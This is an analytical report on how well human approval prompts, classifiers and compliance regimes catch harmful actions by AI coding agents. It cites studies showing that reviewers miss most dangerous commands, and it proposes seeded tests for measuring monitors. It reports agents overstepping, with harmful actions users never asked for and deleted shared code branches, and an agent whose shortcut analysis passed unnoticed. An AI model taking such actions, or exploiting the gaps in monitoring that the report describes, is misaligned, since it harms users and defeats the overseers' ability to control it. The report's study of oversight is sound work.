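Published safety results are still uncommon. The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, documents what developers disclosed about 30 prominent agents. For 25 of them, developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about testing by outsiders. The Index tracks public information and does not assess whether the agents are safe.

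Even a published result may not mean much. A vendor can run ten tests and publish the best, or write a test that its own agent will pass. A good score is much more informative when somebody else designed the test, the vendor hadn't seen the cases, and the tester will publish the score whatever it is. If the vendor also has to agree to publication before it knows the score, its agreement is informative too, because a vendor that expects to catch 90% of harmful actions is more likely to agree than one that expects to catch 10%. Agreement isn't informative if the vendor has no idea how good its monitor is, though the vendor would learn that from the test.

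**System cards** are reports in which a developer describes a model's abilities, risks and pre-release tests. Any developer can write a long card and sound frank by admitting to a few harmless failures. It is harder for a developer with a poor model to let outside evaluators choose their own tests and publish what they find, or to give enough detail for others to repeat its tests on the released model. Reporting a false result is then risky, because somebody may contradict it.

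System cards also tend to describe the model, but the harm an agent can do depends on its tools, its permissions and the controls around it. Only four of the 13 agents that the Index classed as most autonomous had published safety evaluations of the agent itself. Even a fully accurate system card may provide little information about how often a customer's own monitor would miss a harmful command.

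Public promises can also carry information if breaking them is expensive. On 23 November 2026, the attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia announced lawsuits against SpaceX, its social media company X Corp. and the former xAI companies over the chatbot Grok. The states accuse the companies of telling users that the safeguards worked while Grok produced sexualised images of children and of adults who hadn't consented (Robinson, 2026, *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety*). Virginia's case rests entirely on alleged misrepresentation and concealment. If such cases succeed, a false safety claim will cost a company more than a true one, as Spence's condition requires.

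The threatened penalty has to be large, though. A vendor that gains 100 from a false claim and has a one in ten chance of getting caught loses on average only if the penalty is above 1,000. Grok's images were also unusually easy to find. Robinson cites a nonprofit's sample-based estimate that the chatbot produced about 3 million sexualised images on X in 11 days, although the estimate did not assess consent. By contrast, when a monitor misses a harmful command inside a company's systems, the public doesn't see it, and the company may not notice either.

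A vendor can also lower its legal risk by promising less. "Enterprise-grade protection" is hard to prove false, so a vendor with a poor monitor can say it as safely as anyone. It would be expensive for that vendor, but cheap for one with a good monitor, to promise a refund of a year's fees if the monitor misses more than 10% of the harmful commands in a test the customer designs.

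## Why do compliance rules favour controls that can be shown?

A company that deploys AI agents has to satisfy auditors, regulators and customers. They can check its policies, training records, logs and approval screens far more easily than they can check the harm these prevent, so their rules tend to require things that are easy to check. This gives the company a reason to put its effort into controls it can show. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from ordinary computer security.

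### Rewarding half the job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs in which some tasks are easier to measure than others. One example is a teacher who gets a bonus based on her pupils' test scores. The bonus makes her work harder on the basic skills in the test, but she may take the time from creative thinking and writing, which the test doesn't measure. A fixed salary can then work better than a bonus, even if the test is accurate.

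A security team that looks after AI agents has a similar choice. Suppose it works 40 hours a week. It can document controls, which an auditor will check, or it can look for harmful actions that the monitor missed and fix the cause, which nobody outside the team sees. Each hour of documentation reduces expected harm by $100 and each hour of looking for misses reduces it by $500. With no bonus, the team splits its time equally. The company then offers a bonus for documentation, and each extra dollar per hour moves one hour of the team's week:

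| Bonus per hour of documentation | Hours documenting | Hours looking for misses | Expected harm prevented per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 | $12,000 |
| $10 | 30 | 10 | $8,000 |
| $20 | 40 | 0 | $4,000 |

With the $20 bonus, the team spends twice as long on documentation and prevents a third as much harm. An executive who sees only the documents would think the bonus had worked.

Whether a reward backfires depends on how much unmeasured work it displaces. If the company can measure documentation perfectly, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward simplifies to

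best reward = B₁ − B₂x

Here B₁ is the value of another hour of documentation, B₂ is the value of another hour of looking for misses, and x is how many hours of looking for misses the team gives up for each extra hour of documentation. With the values above, the best bonus is 100 − 500x dollars per hour of documentation. If documentation displaces nothing, the company should pay its full value of $100. If each hour displaces 0.2 hours of looking for misses, the best bonus is zero. In the 40-hour week x is 1, so the company should discourage documentation if it can. But x can also be negative, because some documentation, such as a list of the systems each agent can reach, may help the team find faults faster. The company should then pay more than $100 an hour for it.

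In the model, the reward keeps growing, whereas many compliance rules have a pass mark. Once a company has enough documents to pass, it gains little by writing more and can spend the rest of its time looking for faults. The problem is therefore likely to be worst at companies that can barely pass.

The problem also shrinks when someone can check the hidden part of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that contracts for commercial buildings commonly reward finishing on time, while contracts for home renovations rarely do. They think this is because commercial buyers are better at checking quality, so the builder can't finish faster by doing worse work. Similarly, an auditor who measured a monitor's detection rate could reward good documentation with less risk that detection would be neglected.

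### Why managers buy what others buy

Companies also choose controls to avoid blame, and Grigg argued that this leads them to buy the same security products. Grigg separates the direct cost of a breach, such as stolen money, from the cost of bad publicity. If the publicity costs more, a company may do best to accept some theft and buy whatever leaves it least open to criticism.

The resulting "best practices" are slow to change. When one company adopts a new control, its competitors must either buy it too or argue that it is useless, and arguing is cheaper. Grigg thinks regulators make this worse when they study what each company does in private and turn it into a common framework.

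A manager can have good reason to choose the weaker product. Suppose a standard monitor leaves a 4% chance of a serious incident each year and an unfamiliar one leaves 2%. If an incident happens, the manager has a 10% chance of losing her job if she bought the standard monitor and a 50% chance if she bought the unfamiliar one. Her yearly risk of losing her job over an incident is therefore 0.4% with the standard monitor and 1% with the better one. Anderson made the same point about managers who buy from big suppliers, and added that corporate lawyers praise this as "due diligence".

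If most companies bought the standard monitor to avoid blame, its popularity is very weak evidence of its detection rate, but a board could still take it as a recommendation. But Grigg's account rests on argument and anecdote, and companies can have better reasons to copy each other. A widely used control has had more chances to fail in public, and a company with little expertise may do worse if it designs its own.

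### What the rules for agents ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. This duty doesn't apply yet, because the EU has delayed its rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Even then, many agents will fall outside Article 14. The Act classes a system as high-risk only if it is part of certain regulated products or if its provider intends it for one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. A general coding agent may well meet neither condition.

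Article 14 requires that the person overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. These requirements concern what she can do, and a provider could meet most of them with a clear display, good instructions and a stop button. The company that deploys the system must assign oversight to people with enough competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend it if certain risks arise. But Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act doesn't clearly require this company to implement the provider's oversight measures.

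Suppose a trained reviewer with a stop button catches 5% of an agent's harmful actions. A regulator could argue that this isn't effective oversight, but Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate to support that argument. The technical standards meant to supply the detail describe how to measure accuracy but also set no threshold for it. Providers also assess most systems themselves. In practice, then, compliance with Article 14 depends mainly on whether the means of oversight exist. Lawmakers had some reason not to set a minimum, since no single detection rate would suit both a school and a court. Gardhouse and colleagues have a more basic worry that people may be unable to follow or reverse an agent's actions in time, however well a provider designs the controls.

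The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has asked for comments on how to secure AI agents, including whether legal or privacy problems make it harder to monitor agents for security threats. The request imposes no duties, so it does not test whether controls exist or whether they work.

### Logs that companies are afraid to keep

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group generally friendly to industry, argues that a company needs detailed logs to notice that an agent is misbehaving, but that the same logs can contain personal data. Its example is a hospital whose agent helps process insurance claims. To detect attacks and strange bills, the hospital needs a record of every tool the agent used. That record may include medical details, which privacy law restricts. If the hospital can't predict what a regulator will accept, it may record less.

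ICLE argues that a company can be sued for keeping too many logs, while losses from keeping too few are hard to trace to that decision. The US Federal Trade Commission has acted both against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, for using AI surveillance without reasonable safeguards, and against the alcohol-delivery company Drizly, which it ordered to cut down the data it held. ICLE predicts that companies will keep the logs that a specific law requires and skip more useful ones, such as records of unusual tool use. An auditor might then find every required log in place and still learn little about what the agent had done.

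This is a prediction, and ICLE offers no figures on what companies that use agents log. Its closest evidence is research that links European privacy law to the disappearance of about a third of the apps on Google Play. That shows privacy rules can change companies' behaviour, but not that they reduce logging. ICLE also accepts that monitoring can itself expose private information, so some of the missing logs may be ones that companies shouldn't keep. A company that finds logging expensive could also use privacy law as an excuse not to do it.

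### Hospitals with more security and more breaches

Researchers who study organisations call adoption symbolic when a company takes up a practice for appearances, and substantive when it makes the practice part of its daily work. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, asked whether this difference could explain why hospitals kept having data breaches while they spent more on security. They had data on more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013, and they counted how many security technologies each hospital used, up to ten.

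Angst and colleagues expected hospitals with more security technologies to have fewer breaches, but found the opposite. They used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how their breach risk changed over time. In one group the risk roughly levelled off after 2006. In the other it kept rising, and it rose faster at hospitals with more security technologies. They called the second group symbolic adopters. These hospitals tended to be smaller and older, to be run for profit or by a religious body, and to belong to smaller health systems.

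But the researchers never observed how any hospital used its technology. The model grouped hospitals using their breach records, so the "symbolic" group would be expected to have more breaches. Small hospitals in small systems may just have had less money and fewer specialists. The label has some support, because six of the seven characteristics that the researchers expected to predict symbolic adoption did so. The exception was teaching hospitals, which they had expected to be symbolic adopters but which were mostly in the other group.

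As with other incident counts, the link between technology and breaches may also have innocent explanations. Better tools may reveal more breaches, and hospitals with more valuable data may both buy more tools and attract more attackers. Angst and colleagues checked whether hospitals were buying technology in response to breaches, and this made little difference to their results. The safest conclusion is that the number of security technologies a hospital had was a poor guide to how secure it was. Judging an agent's safeguards by a checklist risks the same mistake, because on most checklists a control that staff ignore counts the same as one they use every day.

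### Defence contractors who doubt their own scores

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Pentagon's scheme for checking how well its contractors protect sensitive information. It became part of contract law in November 2025. Contractors grade themselves against a federal security standard with a maximum score of 110. Many would also have needed an outside assessment from November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended that requirement on 13 July and kept the self-assessments (Department of War, 2026).

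In August 2026, a company that sells compliance services to these contractors published a survey of 302 of them. According to CyberSheath's *New Report Shows Defense Contractors’ Self-Reported Cybersecurity Scores Are Rising* (2026), average scores had reached a five-year high while contractors' confidence in them had dropped. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) gives the earlier scores and adds that the latest confidence figure covers only contractors that had submitted a score:

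| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average self-assessed score | −12 | +33 | +51 |
| Extremely or very confident that the score is accurate | 94% | 89% | 65% |

The suspension can't explain the drop, because the survey took place in May. Contractors then expected outside assessors within six months, and some had probably begun to look harder at their own evidence. They also had legal reason to be cautious, because the government was prosecuting contractors that misrepresented their security. And being confident that a score is accurate is different from being confident in the security it describes, since a contractor in 2024 may have been sure, correctly, that it deserved a score of −12.

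Some of the doubt seems justified. Only 63% of the contractors that had gone through an outside review passed at the first attempt, and those that were reviewed early were probably better prepared than the rest.

Another survey found far more confidence. Kiteworks, which sells software for protecting sensitive data, questioned 273 contractors in the days after the suspension. SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Report Finds CMMC Readiness Gap Among Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that 96% were confident their score would withstand review, though only 60% had a current score on file. Among those with the weakest compliance, 80% were still confident. Part of the difference from CyberSheath's 65% must come from the wording, because CyberSheath counted only contractors who were extremely or very confident. The timing may also matter, because the Pentagon had just called off the reviews, which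 made it easier to feel confident about them.

Kiteworks (2026) concluded that confidence was a poor guide to readiness and built its own measure from eight facts about each contractor, including whether it has documented its self-assessment, hired an outside assessor and committed at least $150,000. These facts are easier to check than confidence, but a company could do all of these things without stopping any intrusions. The Pentagon's score has a milder version of this weakness. Even if +51 is accurate, it describes which required measures a contractor has in place, and the contractor's losses also depend on how well those measures work.

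### The case for compliance

Compliance rules help security teams get money. A manager who can't prove that a monitor prevents harm may find it much easier to tell her board that the law requires one. Contractors in CyberSheath's survey budgeted an average of $155,204 a year for compliance, up sharply from the year before, and only about a quarter thought their budget was too small.

Rules can also set a minimum level of security. In 2026, for the first time, each of five basic protections was in place at 40% or more of the contractors surveyed. The most common, multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, was in place at only 63%. The survey can't show how much of the increase was due to the rules, since contractors may also have been reacting to attacks. But 90% wanted the government to set minimum standards for every federal contractor, perhaps because security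 is easier to afford when competitors have to pay for it too.

Compliance also creates records. Investigators need logs to work out what an agent did, and a prosecutor who accuses a company of lying about its security needs a written claim to compare with the facts.

A rule can therefore be worthwhile and still distort what companies do. Suppose a rule covers 100 companies. Forty had almost no controls, and the rule reduces each one's expected harm by $30,000 a year. The other 60 already had good controls but now spend on paperwork some of the time they used to spend finding faults, so each one's expected harm rises by $10,000 a year. Overall, the rule still reduces expected harm by $600,000 a year. But the boards of those 60 companies will see better audit results while their protection gets worse, and they are the most likely to overrate their controls.

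Cost also matters. Troutman (2026), a law firm, cites government estimates that each CMMC certification can cost a small company about $593,800 if it needs an outside assessment and $388,600 if it can assess itself. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than half of respondents to a Pentagon consultation supported the pause. The Cyber AB, the scheme's accreditation body, replied that there is "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification" and that self-assessment had already failed. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the share of contractors that failed their first outside review supports its argument. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wants the scheme to rely less on assessments at a single point in time.

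Direct evidence that mandatory controls reduce breaches is scarce. Angst and colleagues mention earlier studies that linked more security resources, not legal requirements, to fewer breaches, but their own results pointed the other way. They also cite a 2006 study by Levin, which found that American hospitals facing active inspections and enforcement were more likely to adopt quality-management programmes substantively. This suggests that a rule does more good when somebody checks how people work, although Levin's study was not about security.

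The CMMC surveys can't settle the question either, because they compare scores, budgets and confidence, not losses. The suspension has left some contractors with an outside certificate and others without one. A researcher could compare breaches in the two groups over the next few years, but would have to adjust for prior differences, since the contractors that sought certificates early were probably more careful already.

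## How well do the most visible controls on agents work?

Compliance rules favour controls that a company can show, and few are easier to show than requiring a person to click "approve" before an agent acts. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that a classifier would replace approval prompts as the default in Claude Code on its individual and team plans, and published detailed data on how well the prompts work.

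### One dangerous prompt per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the test, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

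Testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier blocked 800 that testers approved, and testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow from these, and they are consistent:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
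| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both controls would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. An overseer who saw that combined rate of 90% could easily credit the human reviewers with much of it.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command appeared at a random time. If it didn't, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may simply have been the fastest clickers.

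Anthropic also benefits commercially from fewer prompts, since it sells the agent and promotes the classifier as a way to leave its newer models running for hours. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this test, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In an earlier Anthropic evaluation, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents, but it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions.

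In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A user knows what she asked for, so she may do better than the classifier in such cases. A tester working on someone else's project lacks much of this advantage and has none of her own files at risk. People may therefore stop more than 13.6% of dangerous commands in their own work, though testers who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. Only a very large bias would close a gap of 75 percentage points.

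Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the sessions with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users had chosen their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the comparison included only flagged sessions.

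### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic thinks many users are clicking by reflex, but it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone can't show how carefully people review them.

Suppose 10,000 prompts include 10 dangerous commands, and users reject 290 harmless ones for other reasons. A reviewer who catches all 10 dangerous commands approves 97.0% of the prompts, and one who catches none approves 97.1%. As Kasneci and Kasneci point out, a reviewer who approves nearly everything may have a very good model or be reviewing only for show.

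Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its requests for permission, so they evidently don't approve everything they see. But the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because people can reject a plan when they would rather build the software differently.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. If dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, and users stop 13.6% of them in the other three-quarters, users stop only about 10% of dangerous commands overall.

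*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. Some reports fell into both groups. These reports leave out cases where a prompt prevented trouble, so they can't show how often approval works.

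### Why people stop looking

Finding rare dangerous commands through careful review takes a long time. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and reading a command properly takes 30 seconds, a user has to read for more than eight hours, on average, to find one dangerous command. She may reasonably decide to skim, especially if most mistakes are easy to undo.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents give their users too many roles at once. While trying to get her own work done, the user must judge each action, keep track of the plan, remember earlier steps and foresee the consequences. As she answers more approval prompts, she gets tired and begins to approve out of habit, which is called approval fatigue.

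Even a well-rested user can lose track of what an agent has done. Psychologists use the term "situation awareness" for noticing what is going on and understanding what it means. People maintain this awareness while doing a task themselves, but someone who only watches has to rebuild it before stepping in. As a machine does more, its operator becomes less prepared to take over when it fails, which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation.

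Mitchell and colleagues go further and claim that overseeing agents gradually weakens the skills it requires. The evidence for this is weaker. It includes developers' accounts of their own experience and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. Neither measured whether people became worse at catching an agent's dangerous actions.

People may adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions whose effects they must follow over many steps. That is a good reason to expect people to learn more slowly, but they may still learn. The decline in Anthropic's test happened within a session, so it is weak evidence of what users might learn over several years.

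If attention is limited, asking reviewers more questions can make them less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that the second can be less safe. Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how this could happen. Suppose a company asks about every command, and its tired reviewers stop 5% of the dangerous ones. Now suppose it asks only about the riskiest tenth, which includes 70% of the dangerous commands, and its reviewers stop 17% of those. It would then stop about 12% of all dangerous commands, more than twice as many as before, while asking a tenth as many questions.

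### A correct answer from the wrong method

A reviewer can pay full attention and still not have the evidence she needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. A request to empty a temporary folder looks harmless unless the reviewer remembers that the agent moved the only backup there an hour earlier.

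*The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes similar problems in a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing coding agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged those results across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent all of them.

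That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the agent's answer was accurate enough to pass. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer. With other flies, the same method could have produced a badly wrong result.

In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one. If an agent confuses them, it can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the code will still run without errors. The lead researcher had a quick check, a graph of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite phase. A gross error would show up in the graph within seconds, but the graph can look right when the labels are off by one frame.

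Giving reviewers all the data doesn't solve the problem. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents worked together on a simple question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. A reviewer reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to get through it and might still not know why the agents made a particular choice.

Passi and Singh argue that an overseer needs to know what the system can do, see clearly what it is doing, have control over it, and have the chance to intervene in time. In the systems they observed, vendors mostly provided ways to intervene, such as approval prompts and pause buttons, but a pause button is of little use to an overseer who can't tell when to press it.

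The laboratory cases, which come from one laboratory's test tasks, show that checking an agent's output can miss serious mistakes, but not how often that happens. Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell and Ghosh, so the two works aren't independent support for the same argument.

### When a reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) objects more broadly that people can't reliably do the checking these policies expect of them, a conclusion he drew from earlier research. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two disputed American risk-assessment tools, one for criminal justice and one for child welfare.

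Green argues that the policies therefore help legitimise flawed systems. Because a person will check the decisions, officials can adopt a system they would otherwise have had to reject. When the system makes a mistake, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

Even a weak reviewer helps a little if officials would otherwise have used the same system with nobody checking it. But if they would have rejected the system without a reviewer, the reviewer's presence has led them to take a risk.

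The same is true of a company deciding what an agent may do. In the earlier example, an uncontrolled agent with access to the production database creates an expected loss of $50,000 a year. Suppose the company would deny the agent access unless somebody approved its commands. If that person stops 13.6% of the dangerous ones, the expected loss is $43,200 a year, compared with zero if the agent had no access. The approvals reduce the harm from an agent that has access, but the company grants that access only because it trusts the approvals.

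Green's evidence doesn't transfer directly to agents because he studied policies on government algorithms, many of which give officials a prediction or a score. But governments still rely heavily on human review, which Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, says is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules for public-sector AI.

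Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm in writing, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and obtain public approval before they start. Requiring evidence would fill the gap in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which sets no minimum detection rate. Gaube, Langer and colleagues suggest what the evidence should cover in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026). They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a reviewer who approves many cases but reduces neither isn't effective.

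### Would training the reviewers help?

A company could respond to these findings by training people to review more carefully. Employers have tried this for years with phishing, where criminals send deceptive emails to get people to click on a link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation.

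The organisation randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, then sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. Those who clicked on the link saw a training page, or an error message if they were in the control group.

Training had a real but small effect, with the trained groups clicking an average of 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. After adjusting for differences such as which emails people received, Ho and colleagues estimated that training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5%. By the end of the trial, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

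One reason is that few employees engaged with the training. They completed only 24% of the sessions, and more than half of all sessions lasted less than ten seconds. Those who finished an interactive session were less likely to click on later emails, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The organisation also required a yearly security course, and employees who had taken it recently did no better than those who had taken it long before.

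The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. About 1.8% of recipients clicked on the least effective email and 30.8% on the most effective. If a company sent the most effective email before a course and the least effective one afterwards, clicks would fall by 29 percentage points even if the course taught nothing. Its managers would probably conclude that the course had worked very well. They would need an untrained control group to discover the mistake.

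SC Media reports that when Mirian asked an audience of security professionals to raise their hands if they believed phishing training worked, about half did. This is only weak evidence that security professionals overrate the training, because someone who counts a small improvement as "working" could reasonably have raised a hand.

Someone approving an agent's commands, like someone reading email, has to notice an occasional danger while trying to get something else done. The approver at least knows from the prompt that she has a decision to make, but the trial still gives reason to doubt that a short course for approvers would achieve much.

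### Can reassurance or deterrence justify weak approval?

Schneier coined the term "security theatre" for measures whose main purpose is to make people feel safer. He usually criticises such measures, but he defends some in *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007). His example is a hospital that fitted newborns with electronic bracelets that set off an alarm if someone carried a baby out of the maternity ward.

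About 233 babies had been abducted this way in the United States over 22 years, or roughly one in 375,000 births. Schneier thought the bracelets mainly helped mothers relax while staff took their babies away for tests. The mothers' fear was greater than the risk, and a cheap bracelet brought that fear closer to the actual risk. He makes a similar case for tamper-resistant seals on medicines. A poisoner could get past them, but they calmed an exaggerated fear of poisoning in the 1980s.

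Approval prompts don't quite fit the definition, because they stop some harmful commands, as their designers intended. Still, someone might defend weak approval on the same grounds. A nervous new user might refuse to try a low-risk agent unless it asked before each step. A week of prompts could show her what it does and give her a sound reason to trust it with small jobs.

This defence fails for most overseers, though. Schneier could compare the mothers' fear with a known rate of abduction, but nobody has a comparable rate for serious harm by a company's agents. Overseers also don't seem especially frightened, judging by the confidence they expressed in surveys, and reassuring people who are already confident could make them underestimate the risk.

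People can also keep feeling safe after the threat has grown. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, an account of a talk he gave, mentions an audience member who raised this objection. Companies often give an agent more access after a few quiet months, so the risk can grow while the prompts look the same.

Schneier adds that visible measures can protect a hospital in court, where a jury may sympathise with a grieving mother regardless of the statistics. A company whose employee approved a disastrous command may benefit in the same way, but the employee doesn't. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for failures that others largely caused.

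Deterrence is an even weaker justification for requiring approval. An agent that misunderstands an instruction won't understand it any better because a person will review its next command. Outside attackers might avoid a company whose reviewers look closely, but they have less reason to avoid one whose reviewers approve nearly everything. Requiring approval could deter an employee from asking an agent to do something improper, but only if somebody else reviews the request. In Claude Code's manual mode, the person who gives the instructions usually also approves the commands.

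### When human review does work

People can do much better than they did in Anthropic's test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, a second relied on an AI model to review them, and a third set its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action.

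Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action blocked about 60% of the overreach, the AI model about 54%, and people with their own rules about 40%. The first group made only 18 decisions, presented in plain language, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal. People have much more reason to stay alert in those conditions than when they face hundreds of commands that are nearly all harmless.

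Fewer prompts alone weren't enough. People who set rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet they blocked less overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved most of the overreach when the agent asked. They may have felt safer because they had set rules, but Yan compared designs that differed in several ways, so the study can't show whether that feeling was the cause.

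An overseer with half an hour a day for review could spend six seconds on each of 300 prompts or five minutes on each of six decisions. The longer reviews are likely to be much more useful if they include the actions that could do the most damage. In Dissanayake's experiment, people spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they fixed a hidden defect as on tasks where they missed it.

Reviewing an agent's action is worthwhile only if the stakes justify the reviewer's time. At $100 an hour, a five-minute review costs about $8. If the reviewer would stop 60% of harmful actions, the review pays for itself once an action's expected loss is above about $14. A command with a one in 10,000 chance of destroying a $1 million database has an expected loss of $100, so it is well worth reviewing, but a change to a scratch file is not. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production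 systems themselves.

The reviewer also needs a readable plan that lists the data the agent will change, which changes can't be undone, and how the changes relate to the user's request. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend something similar in *Let the Agent Do It?*, which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. They would make it easier to review important actions and see which are reversible. They would also let users reject an agent's whole approach instead of only its next command, and would stop systems from treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may just be tired.

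This arrangement leaves most actions to other controls. A company that asks people to review six decisions a day needs a classifier, permission limits or backups for the rest. If the filter wrongly marks a dangerous action as routine, the reviewer will never see it.

Finally, the reviewer has to be free to refuse. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotating people between tasks, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the work they approve. If refusing would delay her own project, a reviewer may not refuse even when the plan is clear and she has plenty of time.

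## How can a control's protection be measured?

A monitor's log shows how many actions it blocked, and staff can find out, with some work, how many of those were harmful. To calculate the monitor's detection rate, they also need to know how many harmful actions it missed, and nobody has a list of those. One solution is a seeded test, in which a tester puts known faults into the agent's work and counts how many the control catches.

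Suppose a company plants 200 harmful commands among its agent's ordinary ones over three months, and the monitor catches 120, or 60%. If the monitor also caught 12 real harmful commands in that time, the agent probably issued about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20, of which about eight got through. The estimate is rough because 12 is a small number and the planted commands may have been easier or harder to spot than the real ones.

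Past incidents are a poor substitute for planted faults. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real dangerous actions, taken from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. This left out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch.

### Running a seeded test

The tester first chooses the faults. A company can start with its own past mistakes. Anthropic's incident log, for example, includes an agent that deleted shared code branches after misreading an instruction. The choice of faults can greatly change the result. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, tested Anthropic's classifier on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a considerably higher miss rate than the company had reported. Before the test, the company should also write down the detection rate it expects, so that the result can prove it wrong,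 as Herley recommends.

For human reviewers, the planted faults should be about as rare as real ones. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, so half the cases they saw had cancer, and they missed 12% of the same cancers.

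The radiologists also knew the second session was a study, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But Evans and colleagues point out that people would, if anything, try harder when they thought they were looking at real patients. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, a third of the tasks had a silent defect. Reviewers who see far fewer defects at work may well miss a larger share of them than those participants did.

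Realistic tests are slow. To plant 300 faults at a rate of one in 1,000, a company needs its reviewers to check about 300,000 commands. It can pool the results of many reviewers, but then it learns about the group and very little about any one person. Classifiers are easier to test because they don't miss more faults as a session goes on. The block rate of Anthropic's classifier stayed flat as sessions grew longer, while the human testers' rate fell. A company can therefore run thousands of faults through a classifier quickly and keep the realistic test for people.

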